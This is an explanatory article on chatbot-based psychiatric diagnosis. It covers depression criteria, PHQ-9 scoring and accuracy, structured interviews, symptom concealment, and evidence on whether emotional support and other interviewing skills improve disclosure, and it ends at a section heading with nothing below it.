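# Psychiatric diagnosis by chatbot: symptom questionnaires, emotional support and other interviewing skills

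## What does a psychiatric diagnosis require, and what is a symptom questionnaire for?

A psychiatric diagnosis is a judgment that a person meets the criteria for a particular mental disorder, made after considering what else might explain their state. No blood test or scan can settle whether someone has depression, so doctors rely mainly on conversation. They ask about mood, sleep, energy and thoughts of suicide, follow up on the answers, and watch how the person speaks and moves. Chatbots can now ask such questions too and suggest a disorder.

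A chatbot might be able to diagnose by asking the items on a symptom list and counting the answers, or it might have to interview as a clinician does, with open questions, follow-up, emotional support and checks for other possible explanations. A group of researchers argued for the second view in 2023. Most of the evidence concerns depression, so this section starts with the criteria for diagnosing it.

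### The criteria for depression

Most research on depression uses the definition in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. It has five criteria for depression, A to E, which the 2022 text revision left unchanged, according to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024).

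Criterion A lists nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a marked change in weight or appetite; sleeping too little or too much; agitation or slowed movement; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The person must have had at least five of these during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and they must be a change from how the person was before. Most of the symptoms count only if they occur nearly every day. Some also have a further condition that a "yes" alone cannot confirm. For example, guilt has to go beyond self-reproach about being ill, and agitation or slowing has to be visible to other people.

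The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's work, social life or other functioning (criterion B), and must not result from a drug or another medical condition (criterion C). Someone who satisfies A to C has a major depressive episode. For a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia must also not explain the episode better (D), and the person must never have had a manic or hypomanic episode (E). Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, and hypomania is a milder form of it. A past episode of either generally points to bipolar disorder. So a person who has all nine symptoms today does not have major depressive disorder if they had a manic episode ten years ago.

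A grieving person may be sad, sleepless and unable to eat without being ill. DSM-5 has no fixed rule for telling grief from depression, so the clinician has to judge from the person's history and from how people in their culture express distress after a loss.

The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, is stricter on this point. Mario Maj, who chaired its working group on mood and anxiety disorders, describes the differences in his section of *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* by Stein, Szatmari and colleagues (2020). For a bereaved person, ICD-11 requires at least a month of depression, along with symptoms that are unlikely in ordinary grief, such as suicidal thoughts or extreme feelings of worthlessness unconnected to the person who died. Maj prefers this rule and criticises the DSM-5 note as vague. ICD-11 also adds a tenth symptom, hopelessness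 about the future, which separated depressed from non-depressed people better than about half of the DSM symptoms did. Both systems otherwise require at least five symptoms over at least two weeks, so a chatbot built on either would ask much the same questions about current symptoms.

### How a questionnaire arrives at a score

A symptom questionnaire is a fixed list of questions that a person answers alone, with a score that comes from adding up points. The PHQ-9 (the nine-item depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire) turns the nine DSM symptoms into nine questions. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients at 15 clinics. The person reports how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks, and each answer earns from 0 points ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total therefore runs from 0 to 27. Suppose that a nurse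 who works night shifts answers as follows:

| Problem | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | Several days | 1 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | Not at all | 0 |
| Trouble with sleep | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Tiredness | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | Several days | 1 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | Not at all | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | More than half the days | 2 |
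| Moving slowly, or restlessness | Not at all | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Not at all | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

The usual cut-off is 10, so the nurse screens positive. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, which puts the nurse's score in the moderate band. Kroenke and colleagues chose those boundaries partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember.

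A second scoring method for the same form stays closer to the DSM by counting symptoms instead of using the total score. Five or more symptoms must be present at least "more than half the days", and one must be low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death or self-harm count however rarely they occur. The nurse has only three symptoms at that level, all of which night work could cause, and neither low mood nor loss of interest is among them. By this method, the nurse has no depressive disorder. Another person could answer "more than half the days" to the questions on interest, mood, sleep, tiredness and self-worth, and "not at all" to the other four. That person would also score 10 but would meet the symptom count for major depression.

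A score of 10 therefore means that depression is more likely than before the person filled in the form, and that somebody should look further. In the 2001 study, a mental health professional who did not know the scores interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone. Of the 48 who scored between 10 and 14, the interviewer found major depression in 8, a milder depressive disorder in 17 and no depressive disorder in 23. Kroenke and colleagues called this range a "gray zone". They also expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and past mania before making a final diagnosis, because none of the nine questions covers them.

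The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), which also appears in chatbot research, works the same way, with 21 items. Each item lists statements in rising order of severity, scored from 0 to 3, and the person picks the one that fits best. In the second edition, the BDI-II, a total of 0 to 13 means minimal depression, 14 to 19 mild, 20 to 28 moderate and 29 to 63 severe.

### Screening, severity and diagnosis

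Questionnaires can be used for screening, rating severity or diagnosis, and papers on chatbots do not always distinguish these purposes. Screening is a quick check to find people who may have a disorder so that someone can assess them properly. A severity rating measures how bad the symptoms are, which helps a doctor tell whether a patient in treatment is improving. Diagnosis is the judgement described above, including the exclusions.

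The PHQ-9 does the first two of these by itself. Kroenke and colleagues also promoted it as a diagnostic tool, but they described the clinician scanning the form, verifying the positive answers and applying the exclusions, so the form supplies only part of the diagnosis. Screening also doesn't identify the disorder causing an episode, and further interview may show that a patient who screened positive has bipolar disorder.

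### From questionnaire to clinical interview

Two kinds of standardised interview fall between a symptom questionnaire and a free clinical interview, in which the clinician decides what to ask and in what order. A structured interview has fixed wording and fixed rules for which question comes next. A semi-structured interview has set topics and opening questions, but a trained clinician adds questions and judges the answers. The figures for the two standardised interviews discussed below come from their developers or publishers: Sheehan, Lecrubier and colleagues (1998), in *The Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview (M.I.N.I.)*, and American Psychiatric Association Publishing, in *About the SCID-5*.

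| Method | Example | Who conducts it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questionnaire | PHQ-9 | Nobody; the person answers alone | A few minutes, and about one more for a clinician to review |
| Structured interview | MINI | A clinician after brief training, or a lay interviewer after longer training | About 15 minutes |
| Semi-structured interview | SCID-5, clinician version | Someone with clinical training and experience of diagnosis | 30 to 120 minutes, more in complex cases |
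| Free clinical interview | First appointment with a psychiatrist | A fully trained clinician | No set length |

The MINI (Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview) has 16 modules, which cover the most common disorders and suicide risk. Nearly every module opens with two to four screening questions. To save time, the interviewer continues with the module only if the person answers "yes" to some of these.

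Clinicians and trial sponsors have asked the psychiatrist David Sheehan whether patients may complete the M.I.N.I., the diagnostic interview he wrote, alone on a screen. Sheehan (2026), in *Can the M.I.N.I. International Neuropsychiatric Interview Be Self-Administered?*, answers no. One question in the depression module asks whether the person felt worthless or guilty almost every day. If the answer is yes, the interviewer must ask for examples and decide whether they amount to a delusion, such as a fixed false belief of being ruined or deserving punishment. The decision changes the diagnosis, because depression with psychotic features is a separate category. Other items depend on observation. Sheehan describes patients who move and speak very slowly during the interview but deny being slower than usual.

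Sheehan also reports that in the 1990s the MINI's developers let some patients in the original validation study rate themselves, and that this led to missed or wrong diagnoses, especially of psychosis, mania and drug dependence, and in patients with several disorders at once. Missing mania is dangerous because an antidepressant may make it worse. This is one of the few cases in which researchers kept the questions and removed the interviewer, but Sheehan owns the MINI's copyright and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

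The SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM) is semi-structured, despite its name. The interviewer has to draw out descriptions and keep asking until there is enough information to decide whether the person meets each criterion. This takes skill. The publisher advises that users should ideally be able to conduct a diagnostic evaluation without a script, and Columbia Psychiatry's *Overview of SCID-5 Training Materials* lists a web course of more than eight hours for the research version.

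The same publisher sells a shortened version, the QuickSCID-5, which shows what the follow-up questions are for. It consists almost entirely of yes/no questions, usually takes 30 minutes or less, and can be given by any clinician, including trainees. The publisher warns that it may produce more false positives than the full SCID but considers this acceptable for screening. The QuickSCID-5 screens for psychotic symptoms but does not diagnose psychotic disorders, because the publisher does not recommend diagnosing schizophrenia from yes/no answers.

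### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy of a questionnaire or chatbot by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is another assessment that they treat as correct. In the PHQ-9 study, the reference standard was the telephone interview.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test flags. In that study, 36 of the 41 patients with major depression scored 10 or more, a sensitivity of 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the test does not flag. It was also 88% (472 of 539). But only about a third of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression. Patients without it outnumbered patients with it by 13 to 1, so a 12% error rate among those without it produced 67 false positives.

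Kappa measures how well two assessments agree after accounting for chance agreement. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 people and each diagnoses depression in 20. Both diagnose it in 12 people and neither does in 72, so they agree on 84%. If each had assigned 20 diagnoses at random, they would have agreed on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

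All these figures depend on the reference standard, and the standard interviews do not give the same results. Levis, Benedetti and Riehm (2018), in *Probability of major depression diagnostic classification*, pooled individual data from 57 studies and 17,158 people. At similar PHQ-9 scores, the odds of being classified as having major depression were about twice as high with the MINI as with the CIDI, a fully scripted interview that lay interviewers can give. Among people with high scores, the odds were about half as high with fully scripted interviews other than the MINI as with semi-structured ones. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, examined a separate set of 46 studies of women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The odds were nearly four times as high with the MINI as with the CIDI, but only three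 studies had used the CIDI and the estimate is very uncertain. Each study in both analyses used a single interview, so the comparisons are between different groups of people, with statistical adjustment. Still, a chatbot's measured accuracy could change with the choice of interview alone. If a study's reference standard is itself a questionnaire, the study shows only how well the chatbot reproduces that questionnaire.

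### Two kinds of chatbot

In a rule-based chatbot, a designer writes every question and branch in advance. The program matches the person's reply to a menu option or keyword and moves to the next scripted line, so the same answers always lead down the same path. If the chatbot presents the PHQ-9 one item at a time and adds up the points, it is giving a questionnaire, however friendly the wording. A rule-based chatbot with more branches comes close to a structured interview.

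A chatbot built on a large language model has no script of that kind. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it composes each reply from the conversation so far and from written instructions. A developer can instruct it to cover the nine symptoms and ask about duration, but cannot know exactly what it will write. It could ask the night-shift nurse whether the bad sleep began before the night work did, though nobody wrote that question. It could also fail to ask about past mania, or offer reassurance and change the subject just when the nurse was about to say more. It can attempt something like a semi-structured interview, but because there is no script to inspect, researchers have to test whether it does so competently. In a text-only exchange, neither kind of chatbot can see tears or slowed movement, which a clinician meeting the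 patient in person can count towards the diagnosis.

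## What do symptom questionnaires miss?

The PHQ-9 takes a few minutes, costs almost nothing and works fairly well as a screening test. Anyone who builds a chatbot to ask about depression has to show that it does better than the PHQ-9, so the questionnaire's accuracy matters here as much as what it misses.

### Accuracy as a screening test

The best estimates come from researchers who pooled individual participants' data from many studies instead of averaging the published results. Published results can mislead because researchers sometimes report only the cut-off scores that worked well in their own sample. In an earlier analysis of published results, sensitivity appeared to rise with the cut-off, which is impossible in complete data because a stricter cut-off never catches more people.

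*Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) covered 58 studies with 17,357 people. In 29 of them (6,725 people), the reference standard was a semi-structured interview, which comes closest to a clinician's own assessment. Against that standard, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85. An update, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), covered 100 studies with 44,503 people. In the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews (11,234 people), sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85.

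Suppose 1,000 people fill in the form and 100 of them are depressed, which is close to the share in the updated data. With a sensitivity of 0.85, 85 of the 100 score 10 or more and 15 do not. With a specificity of 0.85, 135 of the other 900 also score 10 or more. So 85 of the 220 positive screens, or about 39%, are correct. Negative results are far more reliable, since 765 of the 780 people who score below 10 (98%) are not depressed.

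A different cut-off changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The table applies Negeri and colleagues' accuracy figures to the same 1,000 people.

| Cut-off | Depressed people found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Positive screens that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 423 | 19% |
| 8 | 92 | 234 | 28% |
| 10 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 12 | 75 | 90 | 45% |
| 15 | 52 | 36 | 59% |

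Even at 15, a cut-off that misses almost half of the depressed people, about four in ten positive screens are wrong.

These are averages, and the form's accuracy can differ considerably between places. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* describes 676 patients in chronic care in South Africa, about one in nine of whom had depression according to the SCID interview. The depressed patients scored 9.4 on average, just below the cut-off of 10, and only 42% of them reached it.

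The form seems to produce fewer false alarms in the general population than in clinics. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, analysed the answers of 8,301 American adults in a national health survey, of whom 788 (9.5%) scored 10 or more. With a specificity of 0.85, at least 15% would have scored that high even if nobody in the sample had been depressed. Most of the people in the accuracy studies were patients, so the results of those studies may not apply to a chatbot that anyone can use.

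### Positive screens counted as cases

Researchers often report the share of people who score 10 or more as the prevalence of depression, meaning the share who have it. In the worked example, this would give 22% when the true figure is 10%. *Depression Prevalence Based on the PHQ-9 vs. SCID* (Levis et al., 2020) compared the form with the interview in 44 studies, in which 9,242 people had completed both. The form put prevalence at 24.6% and the interview at 12.1%. On average across the studies, the form's figure was 2.5 times the interview's. The ratio was 3.8 in studies with a true prevalence under 10% and 1.3 in those with 20% or more, because the rarer depression is, the more people there are who could be false positives.

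With a higher cut-off of 14, the pooled difference between the questionnaire and the interview shrank to half a percentage point, but in more than half of the 44 studies the questionnaire's figure was still at least a quarter too high or too low. The stricter scoring method described earlier, which counts symptoms instead of adding up points, did no better.

A questionnaire and an interview can also give similar prevalence estimates while disagreeing about who is depressed. In a German survey of 4,483 adults, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, prevalence was 2.7% by the symptom count on the form and 3.9% by the fully scripted CIDI. Only about half of the people classified as depressed by the form were also classified as depressed by the interview, and kappa was 0.43. Some of this disagreement is due to the interview. Levis and colleagues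 cite a study in which the CIDI was repeated after an average of two days, and kappa between the two diagnoses of depression was only 0.52. For the SCID, kappa was 0.74 over nine days.

Defenders of questionnaires reply that nobody should use them this way, and Levis and colleagues agree. The PHQ-9's cut-off is deliberately broad, so that a clinician can assess the people it identifies. In practice, people often use questionnaires without that follow-up. The 2020 paper cites a search for studies that claimed in their titles to measure the prevalence of depression, in which 89% had used only a screening questionnaire. It adds that some doctors use the score to diagnose and treat individual patients. The defenders are right about what the forms are for, but this means that most of the work of diagnosis remains after the form is complete, and a chatbot that offers a diagnosis has to do it.

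### Other explanations for the symptoms

The PHQ-9 leaves a clinician to check for past mania, bereavement and physical illness, and its accuracy figures don't reflect the missing check for mania. Where studies allowed it, Negeri and colleagues counted detecting any major depressive episode as correct, whatever the underlying disorder. If the PHQ-9 flags a person with bipolar disorder who is currently depressed, that therefore counts as a correct detection.

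Grief can raise the score quickly. Someone whose partner died three weeks ago may feel low, take no pleasure in anything, sleep badly and eat little nearly every day. Those four answers add up to 12, and the form has no place to mention the death. Physical illness can also raise the score, because tiredness, poor sleep, loss of appetite and trouble concentrating are common in hospital patients and can be side effects of treatment.

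Any interviewer, including a rule-based chatbot, could ask about a recent death, a new medicine or a past period of unusual energy. Interpreting the answers takes more skill, especially with grief, for which DSM-5 relies on clinical judgement. Some explanations can't be confirmed through conversation. For example, an underactive thyroid gland can cause tiredness and low mood, but doctors confirm it with a blood test, which a chatbot could at most suggest.

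### Duration and impairment

The PHQ-9 asks how often each problem occurred in the last two weeks, so "nearly every day" could describe trouble that began two weeks or ten years ago. The DSM requires symptoms to be a change from how the person was before, and the answer doesn't show that either. Someone who has always slept five hours a night may tick the same box as someone who began waking at three after losing a job.

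The diagnosis also requires distress or impairment. The standard PHQ-9 form ends with a question about how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with others, but the answer does not count towards the score. Two people can both score 12 even if one has stopped going to work and the other carries on much as usual.

These gaps are among the easiest to close. Asking "When did this start?" and "What have you stopped doing because of it?" takes neither clinical training nor much trust, although a vague answer may need a follow-up.

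### Ambiguous questions

People also misread the form. Its instructions ask how often the person has been *bothered by* each problem, which combines how often something happens with whether the person minds. A research team that included the psychologist Margarita Panayiotou tested how people understand this. They gave the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts, to about 850 people in a general and a clinical sample. According to the University of Arizona's *Confused by the doctor's questionnaire?*, participants were then asked to imagine that they had overslept nearly every day but had not been bothered by it, perhaps because they were on holiday. Read literally, the instructions call for "not at all". The preprint *When “Bothered by” Means “Often”* reports that 55% of the general sample and only 16% of the clinical sample chose that answer.

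The participants then explained how they had answered the real form a few minutes earlier. In the published version, Panayiotou (2025) reported that 21% of the general sample and 12% of the clinical sample had followed the instructions. The others had reported how often the symptom occurred, or had used a mixture of the two approaches. Psychiatric News' *Are Patients Filling Out the PHQ Screener Correctly?* notes that the team used a slightly adapted form and that other researchers still need to repeat the study in other settings and languages.

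The misreading can change scores. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a randomised trial with 200 American adults who had depression or anxiety. Everyone answered the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire twice in one telephone call. Before the second round, the interviewer stressed the word "bothered" to one group and explained that only bothersome symptoms count. That group's scores fell substantially compared with the group that heard the standard instructions both times, enough to move some patients into a lower band of severity.

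A person filling in a form alone has nobody to ask what a question means. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, give this as a reason for building a chatbot that takes people through the PHQ-9 and asks again when an answer is unclear. Clarifying a question takes patience and an understanding of the question, so a stranger or a program could do it. However, researchers tested the cut-off of 10 on answers from people who had interpreted the form themselves, sometimes wrongly. If a chatbot explains the instructions properly and scores fall as they did in the trial, 10 may no longer be the right cut-off, and the accuracy figures above would not apply to the chatbot's version.

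### Overlap between disorders

Many symptoms belong to more than one disorder. Generalised anxiety disorder, for instance, is persistent worry that is hard to control. DSM-5 lists six accompanying symptoms: restlessness, tiring easily, poor concentration, irritability, tense muscles and disturbed sleep. Restlessness, tiredness, poor concentration and disturbed sleep are also on its list for depression. An anxious person who reports the last three nearly every day, and restlessness on several days, scores 10 on the PHQ-9 without any low mood or loss of interest.

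If the same person also scores high on an anxiety questionnaire, they could have two disorders or a single disorder that raises both scores. Köse and colleagues note more generally that self-report scores cannot distinguish symptoms of major depression from those of other medical or psychological conditions. An interviewer can ask what keeps the person awake, whether they still enjoy things when the worry eases, and which trouble came first. This takes more skill than asking about dates, because the next useful question depends on the previous answer.

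### Symptoms that people hide

A competent interviewer could close most of these gaps without already knowing the person, because the person is willing to answer and only needs to be asked the right question. Better questions help less when the person has decided to withhold the answer.

Many people with depression have avoided telling a clinician about it at least once. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of two online samples of American adults, 4,510 people in all. Among those who had been depressed, 38% in one sample and 29% in the other, whose members were all 50 or older, had at some point avoided telling a clinician. For suicidal thoughts the figures were 38% and 37%. The survey also covered abuse and sexual assault, and the researchers pooled the reasons for all four subjects. People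 gave embarrassment as a reason about 70% of the time. They also gave each of three other reasons more than half the time: not wanting to be judged or lectured, not wanting to face a difficult next step such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist, and not wanting the information in their medical record. The samples were not fully representative, and "at some point" could mean a single appointment many years ago.

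In *Suffering in Silence*, Bell, Franks and colleagues (2011) asked 1,054 Californian adults by telephone what might stop them from talking to their doctor about depression. At least one of 11 reasons applied "a lot" to 43% of respondents. The most common was concern that the doctor would put them on medication (23%), while 16% thought that emotional problems were not the doctor's job and 15% worried about the confidentiality of their records. Few gave embarrassment as a major reason, unlike the people in the online surveys. This may be because many respondents had never been depressed and were only imagining the conversation. Respondents with likely depression (a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more) were more likely to say that a reason applied a lot, for 10 of the 11 reasons.

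Shame seems to deter many young adults from seeking help. In *Identifying barriers to mental health help-seeking among young adults in the UK*, Salaheddin and Mason (2016) surveyed people aged 18 to 25 anonymously online. Of the 123 who reported ever having an emotional or mental health difficulty, 45 had sought no help at all, even from friends or family. When asked what might stop or delay them from seeing a professional in future, 81% chose embarrassment or shame and 84% chose a dislike of talking about feelings. The sample was small and recruited partly through colleges, youth charities and social media, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour.

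Some respondents wrote about a different obstacle: they could not recognise the problem or put it into words. One had not realised that anything was wrong until a visit to the doctor about missing periods. Others thought their troubles were too minor compared with other people's. Similarly, Heinz, Baldofski and colleagues (2021) note in *Doctor, my back hurts and I cannot sleep* that many depressed patients tell their general practitioner only about physical symptoms, partly because of stigma.

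A questionnaire is quite good at prompting people to report symptoms they might not otherwise mention. It lists the symptoms, so people don't have to find the words themselves, and everyone gets the same questions, so nobody has to decide that their trouble deserves attention. Bell and colleagues concluded that many patients will not mention important symptoms unless somebody prompts them.

A form also offers privacy. It is probably easier to tick a box about suicidal thoughts than to tell a doctor about them face to face. The surveys on concealment give this some indirect support, since more than a thousand people reported online what they had kept from their clinicians. But none of these surveys compared what the same person disclosed on paper and in an interview, and the people who answered online risked nothing by being honest. A clinic form has the patient's name on it, is read by a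 doctor, and may go into the medical record. Someone who is afraid of antidepressants or of a permanent record has the same reason to tick "not at all" as to say it aloud. An interviewer can explain who will see the answer and what will happen next, though this helps only if the person believes it. People may treat a chatbot more like a form or more like a doctor, which could affect how much they disclose.

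The accuracy studies cannot show how often patients conceal symptoms. If a depressed patient plays down their symptoms both on the PHQ-9 and to the interviewer who provides the reference standard, the study counts the negative result as correct.

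## Why would emotional support and other interviewing skills help?

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Mental Health Center argued in 2023 that a diagnostic chatbot should respond to people's feelings, which no form can do, to draw out symptoms they would otherwise hide.

### The 2023 argument

In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe that psychiatric outpatients often feel ashamed or afraid to reveal their true condition and find it hard to describe their mental state objectively. Even experienced psychiatrists struggle to get meaningful answers from them, so a scale such as the PHQ-9 cannot give a trustworthy diagnosis by itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that only collects symptoms will do badly too. It also needs professional skills, and their main example is emotional support.

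The team then worked out with seven psychiatrists what such a chatbot should do. The psychiatrists advised them to start with depression, because the criteria for different disorders vary so much. They agreed on three objectives:

- Comprehensiveness: the chatbot asks about every key symptom of depression, such as sleep, mood and diet.
- In-depth questioning: it follows up the answers. If a patient mentions feeling down, it asks how long this has lasted before it goes on to the next symptom.
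- Empathy: it shows understanding and offers support, so that the patient speaks more freely and gives more information, which can lead to a better diagnosis.

A questionnaire can achieve the first objective. The second requires an interviewer who listens, though not necessarily a warm one. Only the third depends on emotional support, which is mainly meant to get better information, although the team also wanted patients to have a better experience.

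The psychiatrists' experience supports the starting point. They told the team that real patients describe symptoms in vague, everyday language, sometimes refuse to talk, and may play down their symptoms to avoid being a burden. The published evidence that the paper cites, the survey of young British adults described earlier, is weaker because it asked what might stop them from seeking help, and someone already talking to a psychiatrist has overcome at least some of those obstacles. The American survey of people who had concealed depression from a clinician is closer to the claim.

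Neither survey tested whether support makes people more open. The 2023 paper at first relies on the psychiatrists' judgement for this, but the team later compared chatbots with and without instructions to show empathy.

Other clinicians have given similar advice. Cai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools*, showed six counsellors and five psychiatrists a chatbot that turned a 90-item symptom questionnaire into a conversation. The counsellors cared most about empathy and guidance, and the psychiatrists about accuracy and completeness. But one of the psychiatrists complained that after the user said they felt down, the chatbot ignored the emotion and kept asking about illness.

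### Five links that can fail separately

The case for emotional support depends on five claims:

1. Emotional support builds rapport, the person's sense of being understood and able to speak freely.
2. Rapport leads the person to disclose more.
3. Fuller disclosure gives the interviewer better evidence.
4. Better evidence leads to a more accurate diagnosis.
5. A more accurate diagnosis leaves the person better off.

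The psychiatrists' third objective covers roughly the first four, and the fifth is the reason for wanting a diagnosis. Any of the five could be false even if the others are true. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been exhausted since the spring, but does not mention that she thinks about dying. The chatbot replies that this sounds very hard. She may find the sympathy hollow because it comes from a program. She may feel understood but still say nothing about dying, because she fears what would happen next. She may talk openly for twenty minutes about her divorce, which tells the chatbot little about whether she meets the criteria for depression. She may mention a week two years ago when she hardly slept and felt wonderful, and the chatbot may not recognise a possible manic episode. Or the chatbot may reach the right diagnosis, but the nearest clinic may have no appointments for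 six months.

Some of the effect of emotional support is lost at each step towards a more accurate diagnosis. For example, if 30 of 100 depressed people hid something important, support might lead 10 of them to reveal it, and this might change the diagnosis for 5. A study of those 100 people could easily find that they liked the supportive chatbot and told it more, yet be too small to detect any gain in accuracy.

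The other interviewing skills contribute at different points:

| Skill | What an interviewer might say | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | "That sounds exhausting." | Rapport |
| Open question | "How have the last few weeks been?" | Disclosure, including of problems that are on no list |
| Clarification | "When you say depressed, do you mean sad, or more angry?" | Evidence |
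| Follow-up question | "How long has that been going on?" | Evidence |
| Testing other explanations | "Have you ever needed hardly any sleep and still felt full of energy?" | Accuracy of the diagnosis |

Emotional support can improve a diagnosis only if the first four claims all hold, but the question about sleep and energy could improve it even if the person feels no rapport. So if a skilled chatbot is more accurate than a questionnaire, emotional support may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

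Chen and colleagues found some evidence of which skills set human doctors apart. They had psychiatrists interview simulated patients and compared the transcripts with their chatbots' interviews of real people. The psychiatrists and the chatbots asked about the duration and causes of symptoms about equally often. But the psychiatrists asked far more about what each symptom was like, which helps when patients describe symptoms vaguely, and they often asked questions to rule out other conditions, which the chatbots rarely did. The psychiatrists expressed empathy less often than the chatbots. They attributed this to short appointments in ordinary practice and the difference between talking to a simulated patient and a real one. A psychiatrist has little reason to comfort a program, so the comparison probably understates how much support psychiatrists give to patients.

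### Experiments on interview style

The best experiments on how an interviewer's style affects what people say come from a 1980s team that included the child psychiatrist Michael Rutter. Interviewers used four styles with the mothers of children newly referred to a psychiatric clinic. Experts had recommended each style, and the styles differed in how actively the interviewer pursued facts and feelings.

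*Psychiatric Interviewing Techniques V. Experimental Study* (Cox, Rutter and Holbrook, 1981) compared how well four interviewing styles brought out facts. Mothers who could talk freely mentioned most, but not all, of the key issues without prompting. Good factual detail required systematic questions. It also required skill, because the data were better when interviewers noticed cues in the answers and chose their follow-up questions carefully. Important facts specific to one family, which no standard list would include, were common, and all four styles brought them out satisfactorily. The mothers had no general preference for any one style.

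In the companion paper, *Psychiatric Interviewing Techniques VI. Experimental Study* (Cox, Holbrook and Rutter, 1981), all four styles brought out mothers' feelings, apparently for different reasons. Interviewers could encourage emotion by responding to emotional cues, reflecting back what the mother said with little cross-questioning about facts, or asking her how she felt. Expressing sympathy also helped, though more was not necessarily better. Systematic questioning did not make mothers any less forthcoming about their feelings.

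Since all four styles worked, the 1981 experiments could not show how much difference an interviewer's responsiveness makes. *Psychiatric Interviewing Techniques* (Cox, Rutter and Holbrook, 1988) tested this more directly in a second experiment, which compared two styles that pursued facts about equally actively but differed in how actively the interviewer responded to feelings. The more responsive style brought out more emotion, and more often brought out certain feelings that could matter for a diagnosis. It made the most difference to mothers who expressed little emotion unprompted. This lends some support to the 2023 argument, which is mainly about patients who hold back.

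The experiments support the claim that responding to feelings elicits more evidence, but not that it improves diagnosis, because the researchers measured what mothers said and not whether the diagnosis was right. The mothers were also describing their children and families. A man who is ashamed of his own suicidal thoughts has more to hide and might respond differently. Responding to feelings also includes asking "How did you feel about that?", which isn't emotional support because it offers no comfort.

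### How the wording of a question affects the answer

Psychiatrists do not always ask about sensitive subjects well. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, searched video recordings of 319 British outpatient appointments and found 83 exchanges in which a psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts. Every exchange began with a yes/no question. The phrasing of 62 of these questions suggested that the psychiatrist expected a "no", as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" The other 21 leaned towards "yes", as in "Do you feel life is not worth living?" The answers differed:

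| Phrasing | Questions | "No" | "Yes" | A longer account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites "no" | 62 | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Invites "yes" | 21 | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

The first answer mattered a great deal, because psychiatrists moved on to another topic after a "no". Longer accounts usually conveyed mixed feelings, and psychiatrists tended to respond by pressing for a yes or no. One patient, in tears, said that she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist rephrased the question several times until she answered "no" when asked whether she had ever deliberately harmed herself, then moved on to other symptoms.

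Psychiatrists chose their own wording, so they may have used the reassuring version with patients who seemed safe. McCabe and colleagues checked this against symptom ratings. Patients with more suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to get a question that invited "yes", but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Nine in ten patients had schizophrenia, so the figures may not apply to patients with depression. A randomised trial that the paper cites makes it more plausible that wording itself has an effect. In that trial, doctors who asked patients whether they had "some" other concerns uncovered more concerns than doctors who asked about "any".

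The gap was even wider in hospital emergency departments. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* reports that patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases after questions that invited "no" and in 65% after questions that invited "yes". Some of that gap probably arose because staff asked more directly when they already had reason to suspect self-harm.

Wording questions well is an interviewing skill that doesn't require warmth. A fixed script has an advantage here because it can't slip into a leading question such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?", as a clinician might at the end of a long day. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research, notes that the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts has proved accurate for screening. A language model could word such a question well or badly. A script, however,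 can't respond usefully to a patient who answers a yes/no question by crying and talking about something else.

### Where a fixed script fails

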